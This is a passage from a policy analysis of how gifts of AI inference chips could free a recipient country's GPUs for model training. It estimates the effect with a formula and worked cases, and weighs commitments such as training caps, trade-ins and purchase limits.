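A chip generating rollouts must run the model being trained, whose weights change every cycle. A programmable inference chip can load the new weights each time. The closest published comparison is between Nvidia's H20, which has fast memory but little computing power, and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating rollouts, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at updating weights.

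They then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths, using H20s to generate rollouts and H800s to update the model. On the same budget, this was up to 1.5 times as fast as using one type of chip for both jobs. *RollArt* (2025) describes this division of labour as typical. Much weaker chips can also help. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), Li, Nie and colleagues generated some rollouts on the BI-V150, which has about a tenth of the H800's computing power and costs $0.22 an hour, compared with $2 for the H800.

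The H20 can also train, so these experiments are only an analogy for inference-only chips. But the H20s in the mixed system did no updates, so a chip that can't do them could have done the same job with comparable memory and software. Nvidia's LPX racks would be less convenient because they need GPUs alongside them to generate text.

Different chips can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. The training update relies on those probabilities, and Senghaas and colleagues warn that the mismatch can crash a run after several days. They addressed this by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differed too much. A state using unfamiliar donated chips would have to do similar work, but it could start from published methods.

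The inference chips don't have to be in the same place as the training chips either. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with about a trillion parameters. An outside company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts in data centres in the United States and Europe that had no direct link to the training cluster. So a donor could keep its chips at home and still contribute to the recipient's training if it let the recipient upload its own weights.

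### Stale rollouts and slow transfers

When generation happens far from the training GPUs, new weights take time to reach the generating chips. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that sending a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes, as long as three and a half of INTELLECT-3's cycles. The generating chips can either wait or continue with the old weights. If they continue, their rollouts become stale, meaning they come from an earlier version of the model. Training on rollouts that are too stale can make learning unstable.

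Some delay does not harm training. In a test for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well from rollouts up to four updates old as from fresh ones. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any rollout generated by more than eight successive versions of the model. Chen and colleagues allowed a gap of up to 16 updates. At 25 minutes per cycle, eight updates take over three hours and 16 take nearly seven.

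Developers can also send much less data by sending only the values that changed. Each cycle changes the weights so slightly that most round to the same stored value as before. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed per cycle in six open models. Sending only the changes was 12 to 40 times faster than sending the whole model, even in tests where 3% or 5% of the values changed. Cursor reduced each update of its trillion-parameter model to a few gigabytes and sent it through ordinary cloud storage.

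A very slow connection would still be an obstacle. One proposal mentioned earlier would limit racks that only output text to 100 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a 5-gigabyte update would take about 14 hours, or more than 30 of INTELLECT-3's cycles, so the rollouts would be staler than these developers allow. An update for a model with 8 billion parameters might be only 40 megabytes and arrive in about seven minutes. The limit would therefore hinder reinforcement learning on the largest models much more than on small ones.

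### Chips with a fixed model

A model-specific chip can't run updated versions of its model. If reinforcement learning starts from the chip's built-in model, the chip can generate rollouts for the first few cycles, but after that its rollouts will be too stale. Taalas needs about two months to make chips for a new model, far longer than any delay developers tolerate.

HC1's low-rank adapters may offer a partial way round this. A recipient could train only these small sets of extra weights on GPUs and load each new version onto the chip. The GPUs would have to closely reproduce the chip's heavily compressed weights. Even then, the recipient could improve only the model the donor had chosen, and only as far as adapters allow.

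A fixed model can also grade the attempts of a model in training. For INTELLECT-3, a separate model with 7 billion parameters rechecked maths answers that the grading program had marked wrong. Moving grading to inference-only chips wouldn't free many GPUs, because a grading model often only has to read an answer, not write one. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes the time grading takes as negligible. Chen and colleagues note that judging writing is slower, because it may need a language model, while a simple program is enough for maths and coding.

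A model-specific chip could also help prepare the problems. Senghaas and colleagues had a small fixed model attempt each of 21,200 maths problems eight times to remove the ones that were too easy. But the chip's largest direct uses are probably synthetic data, distillation and research agents, which all depend on how good the built-in model is.

### Counting the gift once

A gift contributes directly when the donated chips themselves do training or research work. The same gift can also have a substitution effect, but each hour of a chip's work can contribute in only one of these ways.

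Suppose the ministry uses all 1,000 of its H100s to run its chatbot, and receives programmable inference chips that can do as much inference as those H100s. The ministry wants to improve an open model with reinforcement learning. As in INTELLECT-3's training, this needs roughly three GPUs generating rollouts for every one updating weights.

The ministry could move the whole chatbot to the donated chips and use 750 of its H100s to generate rollouts and 250 for updates. All of the gain would then come from substitution. Or it could use a quarter of the gift for the chatbot and the rest for rollouts. That would free only 250 H100s, which would do the updates while the other 750 kept running the chatbot. The gift would then contribute the equivalent of 750 H100s directly and 250 through substitution.

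Training gains the equivalent of 1,000 H100s whether the gift frees 1,000 GPUs or generates as many rollouts as 1,000 GPUs would. Adding the two to get 2,000 would count the same chips twice. The ministry also can't use the whole gift for rollouts, because it would then have no free GPUs to update the weights.

The same mistake can happen when the recipient serves no users. Suppose a laboratory uses 300 H100s to generate rollouts and 100 to update weights. If donated chips take over all the generation, 300 H100s become available for other training work. The laboratory has gained the equivalent of 300 H100s, and counting both the donated chips' rollouts and the freed GPUs would double that figure. The simplest rule is to count the GPUs released when the donated chips serve users, and to count only the donated chips' own work when they do training work.

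The laboratory serves no users, so the substitution effect can't free any of its chips for training. But if donated chips equivalent to 1,200 H100s generated rollouts, all 400 of the laboratory's own H100s could update weights, and it could do four times as much reinforcement learning as before. A donor who looked only at how many GPUs were serving users would miss this gain. The gain wouldn't extend to pre-training, which uses no rollouts, but the laboratory could start from an open model, as INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 did.

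The two effects can sometimes be added together, because serving leaves chips idle at quiet times. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests, the GPUs used on average less than a fifth of their computing capacity. Generating rollouts in the gaps made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast without breaking the service's limits on response times. The ministry could likewise run its chatbot on the donated chips by day and generate rollouts on them at night. The daytime work would free GPUs and the night-time work would contribute directly to training, so adding the two effects would not count any gain twice.

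The ministry might also save the chatbot's answers and train another model on them. The same inference would then both help a user and add to the training data. But the answers are data, not computing capacity, so they shouldn't be added to the number of GPUs the gift frees.

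## Estimating the effect for three recipients

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much training a gift of inference chips adds. It is still possible to work out roughly how large the effect could be, because it depends mainly on five quantities. A simple way to combine them is:

added training = u × min(d × G, r × S)

G is the size of the gift, measured by the number of GPUs the recipient would need to do the same serving. The displacement ratio is d, so the recipient would release d × G GPUs if it faced no other limit. S is the number of GPUs now serving, and r is the share of their work that the donated chips can take over, so the recipient can release at most r × S. The "min" selects the smaller of these two products. The share of released GPUs that end up training is u. The recipient may rent out the others, use them for scientific calculations or leave them idle.

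In the first example of the ministry's chatbot, G and S were both 1,000, and d, r and u were all 1, so training gained 1,000 H100s. Most real recipients would have lower values of d, r and u.

The formula is new and untested, and it covers only the substitution effect. G should exclude any donated chips that generate rollouts or synthetic data, because the ceiling doesn't limit what they contribute.

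### Three recipients

All computing capacity below is in H100-equivalents. The serving share in Case A is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, and the share in Case B is similar to its figure for Z.ai. The other values are illustrative. In every case d is 0.5 and r is 0.6, while u is 0.8 in Cases A and B and 0.25 in Case C.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C, if it wants to train |
|---|---|---|---|
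| GPUs owned | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| GPUs serving (S) | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Gift (G) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| d × G | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| Ceiling (r × S) | 30,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Added training | 16,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| Rise in training capacity | 32% | 2.5% | from zero |
| Pass-through | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.125 |

In Case A the gift is smaller than the existing serving work, and the ceiling has no effect. Half of the gift replaces GPUs and half provides new serving. The recipient ends up with 66,000 GPUs in training, 4,000 in other uses and 30,000 in serving. Together with the donated chips, those 30,000 serve 40% more than before. Training has grown by a similar proportion, although the donor intended to help only serving.

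Case B has the same gift and the same number of GPUs, but only 5,000 of those GPUs are used for serving, and the donated chips can replace only 3,000 of them. The other 37,000 H100-equivalents of the gift would have to go to new serving, which would make the recipient's total serving capacity more than eight times as large. A developer with so few users might struggle to use that much capacity and would be tempted to generate rollouts with the surplus. If the chips could load new weights, those rollouts might help its training far more than the 2,400 GPUs would. For a recipient like this, the donor's choice between programmable and model-specific chips probably matters more than the substitution effect.

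Case C is a country that uses all of its 2,000 GPUs for serving. If it has no interest in training, d is zero for training purposes, and the gift goes entirely to better public services. If it has wanted to train but couldn't spare the GPUs, a gift of 2,400 or more could release up to 1,200 of them. With few experienced engineers and old GPUs spread over several sites, the country might manage to train on only a quarter of those, or 300. A donor who saw only that every GPU was serving couldn't tell whether the country wanted to train.

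The percentage rise is useless in Case C because the country starts with no AI training. A donor might worry more about the first 300 GPUs in a country that has never trained a model than about another 2,400 in Case B, or it might reasonably think 300 is too few to matter.

### A recipient that keeps the same balance

The displacement ratio d is the hardest input to observe, but one plausible assumption about the recipient's behaviour determines it. Suppose the recipient has N GPUs and always wants a share a of its total capacity in training. Before the gift, it uses aN GPUs for training and (1 − a)N for serving. The gift raises its total capacity to N + G, so it now wants a(N + G) in training, which is aG more than before. The donated chips can't train, so the recipient has to release aG GPUs from serving. The number released is also d × G, so d = a as long as the recipient doesn't reach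 the ceiling.

This is why d is 0.5 in Case A, where the recipient trains on half of its GPUs. It wants to use 70,000 of its new total of 140,000 for training, but ends up with 66,000 because a fifth of the released GPUs go elsewhere. A more determined recipient would release 25,000 GPUs to make up the shortfall.

The assumption also explains the 32% figure. A recipient that keeps the same balance between training and inference increases its training by the same percentage as its total capacity, apart from the GPUs that are lost. In Case A, the gift adds 40% to total capacity, and 80% of 40% is 32%. A recipient that trained on a quarter of its GPUs would also gain 32%, though it would start with less training.

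In Case B, a is 0.95, and the recipient would like to train on another 38,000 GPUs. The gift can release only 3,000, so replacing 0.5 with 0.95 in the formula doesn't change the result. A recipient with 100,000 GPUs, a gift of 40,000 and r at 0.6 releases the most GPUs, 24,000, if it trains on 60% of its GPUs and serves with 40%. If it trained on more, it would have too few serving GPUs to release that many, and if it trained on fewer, it would want to put less of the gift's benefit into training. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic divided its spending in about those proportions in 2025.

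Real organisations don't keep a constant balance as they grow, and their research share can rise or fall. OpenAI's fell between 2024 and 2025, so less than half of its additional computing probably went to research. Anthropic's seems to have risen. If its figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 are comparable, at least 70% of its additional spending on computing went to research, compared with an average of 60% in 2025. This is weak evidence about a gift of inference chips, because both companies were buying or renting general-purpose chips and much else changed that year. But it suggests that a constant balance is a reasonable middle assumption for a large developer.

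This assumption is a poor one for Case C. Households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. A government with very few GPUs may likewise use them all for serving until it has met its most pressing needs, and only then start training. Estimating d from the government's current balance would give zero, even though it might use a large part of any additional capacity for training.

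### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the number of GPUs added to training when one input at a time is reduced or increased by half. The value of u is capped at 1 because a recipient can't train on more GPUs than it releases.

| Input | Case A, input halved | Case A, input up by half | Case B, input halved | Case B, input up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gift (G) | 8,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
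| Displacement ratio (d) | 8,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| GPUs serving (S) | 12,000 | 16,000 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Share that can move (r) | 12,000 | 16,000 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Share that trains (u) | 8,000 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

In Case A, the estimate depends most on the size of the gift and the displacement ratio, d. The donor knows how many chips it is giving, so d is the main uncertainty. If the recipient has a long queue of users, d could be close to 0 and training would hardly change. It could be close to 1 if the recipient already serves everyone it wants to. At 0.75, the recipient reaches its ceiling and adds 24,000 GPUs to training, and a higher value adds no more.

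In Case B, d and G have no effect within these ranges. The result depends on how many GPUs are serving and whether the donated chips can do those GPUs' work. A donor would learn more from an inventory of the recipient's serving GPUs than from predicting how the recipient would divide the gift. The inventory should come first in any case, because the donor can't tell whether the recipient is near its ceiling without knowing S.

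Whatever limits the number of GPUs released, the effect is proportional to u, the share of them that the recipient can move to training. If u is 40% instead of 80%, the effect is half as large. Any commitment that keeps released GPUs out of training lowers u.

Errors in several inputs can add up. In Case A, training gains 4,000 GPUs (8%) if d is 0.25 and u is 0.4, but 30,000 (60%) if d is 0.75 and u is 1. A donor with no inside knowledge of the recipient could hardly rule out either result, so the 16,000 figure indicates the scale of the effect and is not a forecast.

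### Larger gifts and growing recipients

The recipient in Case A reaches its ceiling when the gift is 60,000 chips. It has then released all 30,000 GPUs whose work the donated chips can do, and training has gained 24,000, or 48%. Any larger gift would also add 24,000. Food vouchers have a similar limit, since they can free no more of a household's own money than it already spends on food. Splitting the gift into several shipments would not get the recipient past the ceiling, because each shipment leaves fewer GPUs for the next one to replace.

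Pass-through is a misleading measure of risk when used alone, because it keeps falling after the recipient reaches the ceiling. It falls from 0.4 for a gift of 60,000 chips to 0.2 for one of 120,000, so a donor could halve it by doubling the gift without preventing any training. In Case B, the gift of 40,000 has a pass-through of only 0.06, but it adds the same 2,400 GPUs to training as a gift of 6,000, which has a pass-through of 0.4. A donor that wants to limit the recipient's training should look at the total number of GPUs added to it.

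The ceiling rises as the recipient grows. The recipient can also redirect planned purchases to training, so S should include both the GPUs serving when the donated chips arrive and those that would have been serving later in the donated chips' working life.

Suppose the Case B recipient triples its number of GPUs in a year and still plans to use 5% for serving. Without the gift, it would use 15,000 GPUs for serving. The ceiling rises from 3,000 to 9,000, and the gift adds 7,200 to training. Training still increases by only about 2.5%, because the recipient's planned training has tripled too.

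Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity increased about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, which is even faster than tripling every year. If the Case B recipient grew that fast, its ceiling would rise to 51,000, so the size of the gift would become the limit. Training would gain 16,000 GPUs, as in Case A, but that would be only about 1% of the recipient's training capacity by then.

Growth therefore makes the effect larger in absolute terms for a recipient at its ceiling, but smaller relative to everything else the recipient has. In Case A, where the ceiling isn't the limit, the added training stays at 16,000, so if the recipient triples its GPUs, the increase falls from 32% to about 11%.

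All this assumes that the recipient can keep buying GPUs. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but the computing power of a country under strict export controls might hardly grow at all. Its ceiling would then stay the same, but the gift would also remain large compared with what the country could otherwise get. G also falls as the donated chips become outdated.

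### What 16,000 GPUs could train

A number of GPUs becomes a quantity of training when multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and time. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision commonly used for training. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve between 15% and 35% of this in pre-training on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower connections. At 35%, the 16,000 H100-equivalents in Case A would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days:

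16,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵

At 15% the result would be 1.8 × 10²⁵. Training at 8-bit precision could raise either figure by about half.

Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 (2023) and almost 10²⁷ to train GPT-6 Astra (2026). The GPUs released in Case A could therefore perform about twice GPT-4's training computation in 90 days, but only about 4% of GPT-6 Astra's.

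Ninety days is about as long as OpenAI took to train GPT-4. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the run took 90 to 100 days and that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do around 70 runs of that size in the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Those were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each considerably faster than an H100. So the released GPUs alone would not be enough to train a frontier model of 2026.

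But the recipient in Case A has 50,000 other GPUs in training, and it could run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile. A developer that starts later can overtake a very long run by using better chips and methods. In nine months at 35% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and 66,000 could perform about 5.3 × 10²⁶. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

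The gift could thus let the recipient slightly exceed the size of Grok 4's training run, where it would otherwise fall slightly short. To do so, it would have to use all its training GPUs for a single run, leaving none for experiments. Leading developers use most of their research computing for work other than such large runs, so the recipient would probably spread the extra GPUs over many smaller jobs. Matching GPT-6 Astra would take it about 22 months without the gift and 17 months with it, both well beyond the length at which a run is still worthwhile.

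In Case B, the 2,400 additional GPUs would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly a third of GPT-4's total. The 300 GPUs in Case C would perform about 8 × 10²³, which is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. So if the country in Case C had the data and the engineers, it could train its own model on the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, which Taalas builds into its HC1 chip. It could also download Llama for free, and a model it trained itself would add little danger unless that model did something the public ones couldn't.

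### Why 32% more computing is worth less than it sounds

A developer with 32% more computing can enlarge its model and its training text by only about 15% each, since 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32. The model also learns less from the additional text than from the earlier text, because it has already learned the most common patterns and mostly rarer ones remain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to roughly estimate the gain. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train frontier language models grew about fivefold a year over a similar period. Each roughly equal step in capability has therefore required far more additional computation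 than the one before.

Better methods produced some of that improvement. Epoch AI estimates that they have reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. Combined with the fivefold growth in computing, this means that effective computing grows about 15-fold each year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective computing, a 32% increase in computing raises capability by 0.55 × ln(1.32) / ln(15), or about 0.06 units. The best models improve by that much in about five weeks. The 2.5% increase in Case B is equivalent to three or four days of improvement.

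Such a gain can be hard to see on a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest around the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%. On the WinoGrande benchmark, which they use to set the scale, a model's score would rise from 50% to between 51% and 52%. The score would barely change on a benchmark that was much too easy or much too hard for the model.

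The gain looks larger when measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, meaning how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found that their scale closely tracks this length. By their formula, a gain of 0.06 units corresponds to tasks about 23% longer. That is still less than 32%, but a donor who cares about how long an AI agent can work unaided would find it more worrying than a point or two on a benchmark.

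These conversions assume that the recipient trains much as other developers do, but training methods can matter more than a one-third increase in computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet reviewers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. It reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements other developers had made. Finding such improvements takes many experiments, so the recipient might eventually gain more from moving GPUs to experiments than from adding them to one large run.

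Better methods also make the comparison with GPT-4 less reassuring. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on two benchmarks than older models trained with the same amount of computing. A recipient that used the GPUs released in Case A for 90 days with the methods of 2026 should get a much better model than GPT-4, even if it used no more computing than OpenAI did for GPT-4.

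## Commitments and caps that could offset the effect

A donor that doesn't want its gift to increase training can ask the recipient for a commitment or change the gift. The recipient could agree to cap its training, keep a set number of GPUs on inference, trade in GPUs for the new chips, or stop buying more. The donor could give chips only for new uses, or deliver them in stages and stop if the recipient breaks a promise. No government appears to have tried any of these with inference chips, so their effects have to be estimated by calculation.

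In Case A, half of the recipient's 100,000 GPUs are serving. The donated chips can do the work of 40,000 GPUs but release at most 30,000 from serving. If we assume for simplicity that every released GPU can train, a recipient that releases all 30,000 has 80,000 GPUs in training. Its other 20,000 GPUs and the donated chips together have the serving capacity of 60,000 GPUs, 10,000 more than before.

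A GPU can't train and serve at the same moment, so:

GPUs training ≤ GPUs owned − GPUs serving

A training cap directly limits how much training the country does. A promise to keep GPUs serving fixes the number used for inference, a trade-in reduces the number the country owns, and a limit on purchases stops the number owned from growing.

The table assumes the recipient trains as much as it can without reducing the service its users already had. Serving capacity includes the donated chips. In the last column, the recipient has bought another 20,000 GPUs if its commitment allows.

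| Commitment | GPUs training | Serving capacity | GPUs training after purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Training cap of 50,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Promise to keep 50,000 GPUs serving | 50,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Trade-in of 30,000 GPUs | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| No new GPUs | 80,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Gift only for new uses | 50,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 |

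Staged deliveries are not in the table because their effect depends on which commitment they enforce.

### A cap on training

A cap of 50,000 training GPUs keeps the recipient's training at its previous level, so the whole gift becomes added inference. Any GPUs the recipient buys later can also be used for inference. The cap prevents an increase in training without reducing it only because it equals the number of GPUs already in training. A cap of 70,000 would let the recipient move 20,000 GPUs from inference to training.

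A cap at the current level also stops growth that has nothing to do with the gift. Suppose the recipient had planned to triple its GPUs to 300,000 within a year and keep half of them in training. It would have trained on 150,000, but the cap holds it to 50,000. That is a reduction of 100,000, while a gift of this size could have added at most 40,000. A donor that wants only to cancel the effect of its gift could let the cap rise each year by as much as the recipient's training would have grown anyway. Nobody can observe that figure, and the same problem makes it hard for aid donors to hold a government to its previous spending.

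A cap on training GPUs could also miss some of the chips used for training. If the donated chips can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, training could grow while the number of GPUs in training stayed at 50,000. The agreement could prevent this by counting every chip that does training work, including the donated ones, or the donor could send chips that can run only a fixed model. The recipient's companies may also rent GPUs abroad, and a cap that applied only within the country would encourage them to rent more.

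### Limits on a single training run

Some proposals limit the computation used in a single training run instead of the capacity a country uses for training. They usually aim to prevent anyone from building a model much more capable than today's. Such a limit may do very little to offset the substitution effect.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations per training run. At 35% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so they can finish a run of that size in 67 days. With 80,000 H100s, the run takes 42 days, so the recipient can legally do eight a year instead of five. Alternatively, it could use the 30,000 released GPUs for smaller runs and complete about 15 a year as large as GPT-4's.

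Small runs are useful to developers, since leading companies already use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. A limit on large runs would not restrict that work, and experiments on the freed GPUs could lead to methods that produce a better model with the same 10²⁶ operations.

A developer might also split a large run into smaller ones by stopping just below the limit, saving the model, and starting a "new" run from the saved weights. An agreement can deal with this by counting all the computation that has gone into a model, including any earlier model it started from. Splitting work between places is harder to deal with. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports expert discussions about monitoring thresholds for people who rent computing over the internet. Several experts thought that if a customer could divide a job among ten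 clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the run size that governments want to control. A lower threshold means checking on more researchers and businesses that are doing nothing wrong.

A limit on single runs prevents the recipient from adding its released GPUs to one enormous run. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would rule out the Grok 4-scale run that the gift made possible in Case A. This is a sensible choice for a donor that fears one very capable model but doesn't mind the recipient doing more research. Preventing the additional research would require a cap on capacity.

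A third possibility is to limit the total computation that a country devotes to training in a year. A limit of about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations would match 50,000 H100s running all year at 35% of peak speed. This would offset the gift over the year, but the recipient could train on 80,000 GPUs for seven and a half months and then stop, so its large runs would finish sooner. A capacity cap prevents such bursts, but a recipient that learns to run its GPUs at 45% of peak speed would get nearly 30% more training from the same 50,000.

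### Promises about serving and purchases

A promise to keep 50,000 GPUs serving users has the same effect as the cap on the day the chips arrive, because the recipient has only 50,000 other GPUs to train on. The two differ once it buys more GPUs. Without the gift, a recipient that bought 20,000 might have needed 10,000 of them to keep up with demand from users. If the donated chips meet that demand, it can train on all 20,000. The gift then adds 10,000 GPUs to training without the recipient breaking its promise.

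The recipient could instead promise to keep half of all its GPUs serving, however many it owns. After the purchase it would have 60,000 serving and 60,000 training, the same as without the gift. But if the donated chips already satisfy its users, half the GPUs in every new order would sit nearly idle, and the recipient would soon resent paying for them.

The promise to keep GPUs on serving is also easy to evade once the donated chips handle most of the traffic and those GPUs sit mostly idle. The recipient can leave a chatbot with hardly any users running on 50,000 GPUs and train on the same GPUs at night. It can also keep its oldest GPUs on serving and move the newest to training, unless the promise counts H100-equivalents instead of chips. The donor wants these GPUs kept out of training, so a promise never to train on them would work better, and it would leave the recipient free to rent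 them out or use them for weather forecasts.

A limit on purchases does not affect the GPUs the recipient already has, so the recipient can still move 30,000 of them to training as soon as the donated chips are working. The limit can offset the gift only later. If the recipient had planned to buy 30,000 GPUs for training over the next two years, it would have reached 80,000 training GPUs without the gift. With the gift and a ban on purchases, it reaches 80,000 now and stays there, so the gift makes the increase happen sooner but does not permanently add to it.

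Combining the two promises closes both gaps. A recipient that owns no more than 100,000 GPUs and keeps 50,000 of them out of training can't train on more than 50,000. This amounts to a training cap, but it may be more politically acceptable because neither promise explicitly limits training. However, the recipient loses the main attraction of a direct training cap, which is the freedom to buy as many GPUs as it likes for serving.

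A limit on purchases works only to the extent that it covers other ways to get computing power. A country that makes its own chips can get round a limit on imports. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that China's output of AI chips would be only 1–4% of American output in 2025, so a limit on imports would have been a serious constraint then, but less of one as Chinese factories expanded. Tang and Tran also warn that tighter rules on one route push buyers towards another. Companies may buy or smuggle more chips if they can't rent computing from foreign clouds, or rent if they can't buy. A purchase limit that left out rented GPUs would therefore probably fail.

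### Trading in GPUs

In a trade-in, the recipient gives up 30,000 GPUs in exchange for the inference-only chips and has 70,000 left. If it keeps 20,000 of those on the services that the donated chips can't run, 50,000 remain in training. Its users get the same service as they would with no commitment, because the donor takes only the GPUs that the gift freed.

The trade-in leaves the recipient with 30,000 GPUs' worth less inference than the cap would, but it protects the donor if the recipient changes its mind. Under the cap, the released GPUs stay in the country, and a new government could have them training within a day. The trade-in removes those GPUs, so the recipient could raise its training to 70,000 GPUs only by shutting down services that its citizens use.

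This would be a poor bargain for the recipient. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the cost of about 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so 30,000 would have cost $750 million. In return for giving those up, the recipient would gain only 10,000 GPUs' worth of serving capacity. To offer as much added inference as the cap allows, the donor would have to send chips with the capacity of 70,000 GPUs instead of 40,000. A one-for-one exchange would be even worse for the recipient, because giving up 40,000 GPUs would force it to cut either its training or its most specialised services by 10,000 GPUs.

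A trade-in makes more sense for a recipient whose users already have all the AI they want. A cap would leave the recipient with added inference that is worth little, while in a trade-in the donor could give it money or something else it needs in exchange for its GPUs.

The recipient will offer its oldest and least reliable GPUs, so the exchange has to be based on their tested performance. The recipient may also have GPUs that the donor doesn't know about, or buy replacements the following year. If the donor trains on the surrendered GPUs, the recipient's training stays level while the donor's rises. This may suit the donor, but an agreement meant to slow AI development everywhere would have to require the donor to destroy the GPUs or lock them up.

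### Changing the gift instead

The donor can avoid asking for any commitment by choosing chips for work that no GPU is doing now, since those chips can't free any GPUs for training. It might send clinics without a good internet connection a medical model that runs on site, or build chips for a language that current chatbots handle badly.

The difficulty is knowing what the recipient would have done without the gift, since it may have been about to buy GPUs for the clinics itself. New uses also tend to become permanent. A country that would not have paid for the clinics' AI this year might have paid for it in three years, and from then on the gift would save it GPUs.

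A smaller gift is a cruder but more reliable protection. Chips that can do the work of 5,000 GPUs can free at most 5,000 GPUs for training, whatever the recipient does. A donor unsure about a recipient could start with a gift whose worst possible effect it can accept. The drawback of both approaches is that the recipient gets less, or gets what the donor thinks it needs.

Staged deliveries give the recipient an incentive to keep to a training cap. Suppose the donor plans four shipments of 10,000 chips and will stop if the recipient uses more than 50,000 GPUs for training. A recipient that breaks the cap after the first shipment gains 10,000 GPUs for training and loses 30,000 donated chips. After the third shipment, it can release 30,000 GPUs for training, the most it ever could, and has only 10,000 chips left to lose. The threat of stopping deliveries is therefore weakest when the recipient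 has the most to gain from breaking the cap. Slow detection weakens the threat further. If shipments arrive every three months and inspectors take six months to find a breach, the recipient would get two more shipments before the donor reacted.

The donor can keep some leverage by leaving the shipments open-ended, for example by replacing outdated fixed-model chips only while the recipient complies. But the recipient then has to plan its hospitals' computer systems around deliveries that a foreign government can halt, and it may ask for protection in case the donor stops them for reasons unrelated to training.

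### Two American limits on quantity

The United States has twice written limits on the number of AI chips that other countries could import. Neither was meant to offset substitution, since the chips could be used for training, but they show what happens when a government tries to cap another country's computing power.

The first was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days. It put 18 close allies in a top tier with almost unrestricted access to chips and kept China and other countries under American arms embargoes in a bottom tier with almost none. Most countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland, were in between. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, each of these could import chips with up to 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027. CSIS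 converts this to 49,901 H100s. Once a country used up its allocation, the US government would refuse further licences.

Although the rule described the allocation as a cumulative installed base, it counted only chips imported from 2025 onward, so a country could have earlier imports on top of it. Buyers could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year each without using up the allocation. Governments that gave Washington certain assurances could have their allocations doubled, and a company that met strict security requirements could build up about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027. A country could therefore have ended up with several times its original allocation. A donor that based a purchase limit on such a rule would need to know how many GPUs the recipient already had and how many would arrive under exemptions.

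The rule measured performance instead of counting chips, and a training cap should do the same. CSIS points out that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, and argues that the limit would have become more restrictive as chips improved. The country would have had the same computing power with fewer chips, but it would have fallen behind because other countries' computing power was growing.

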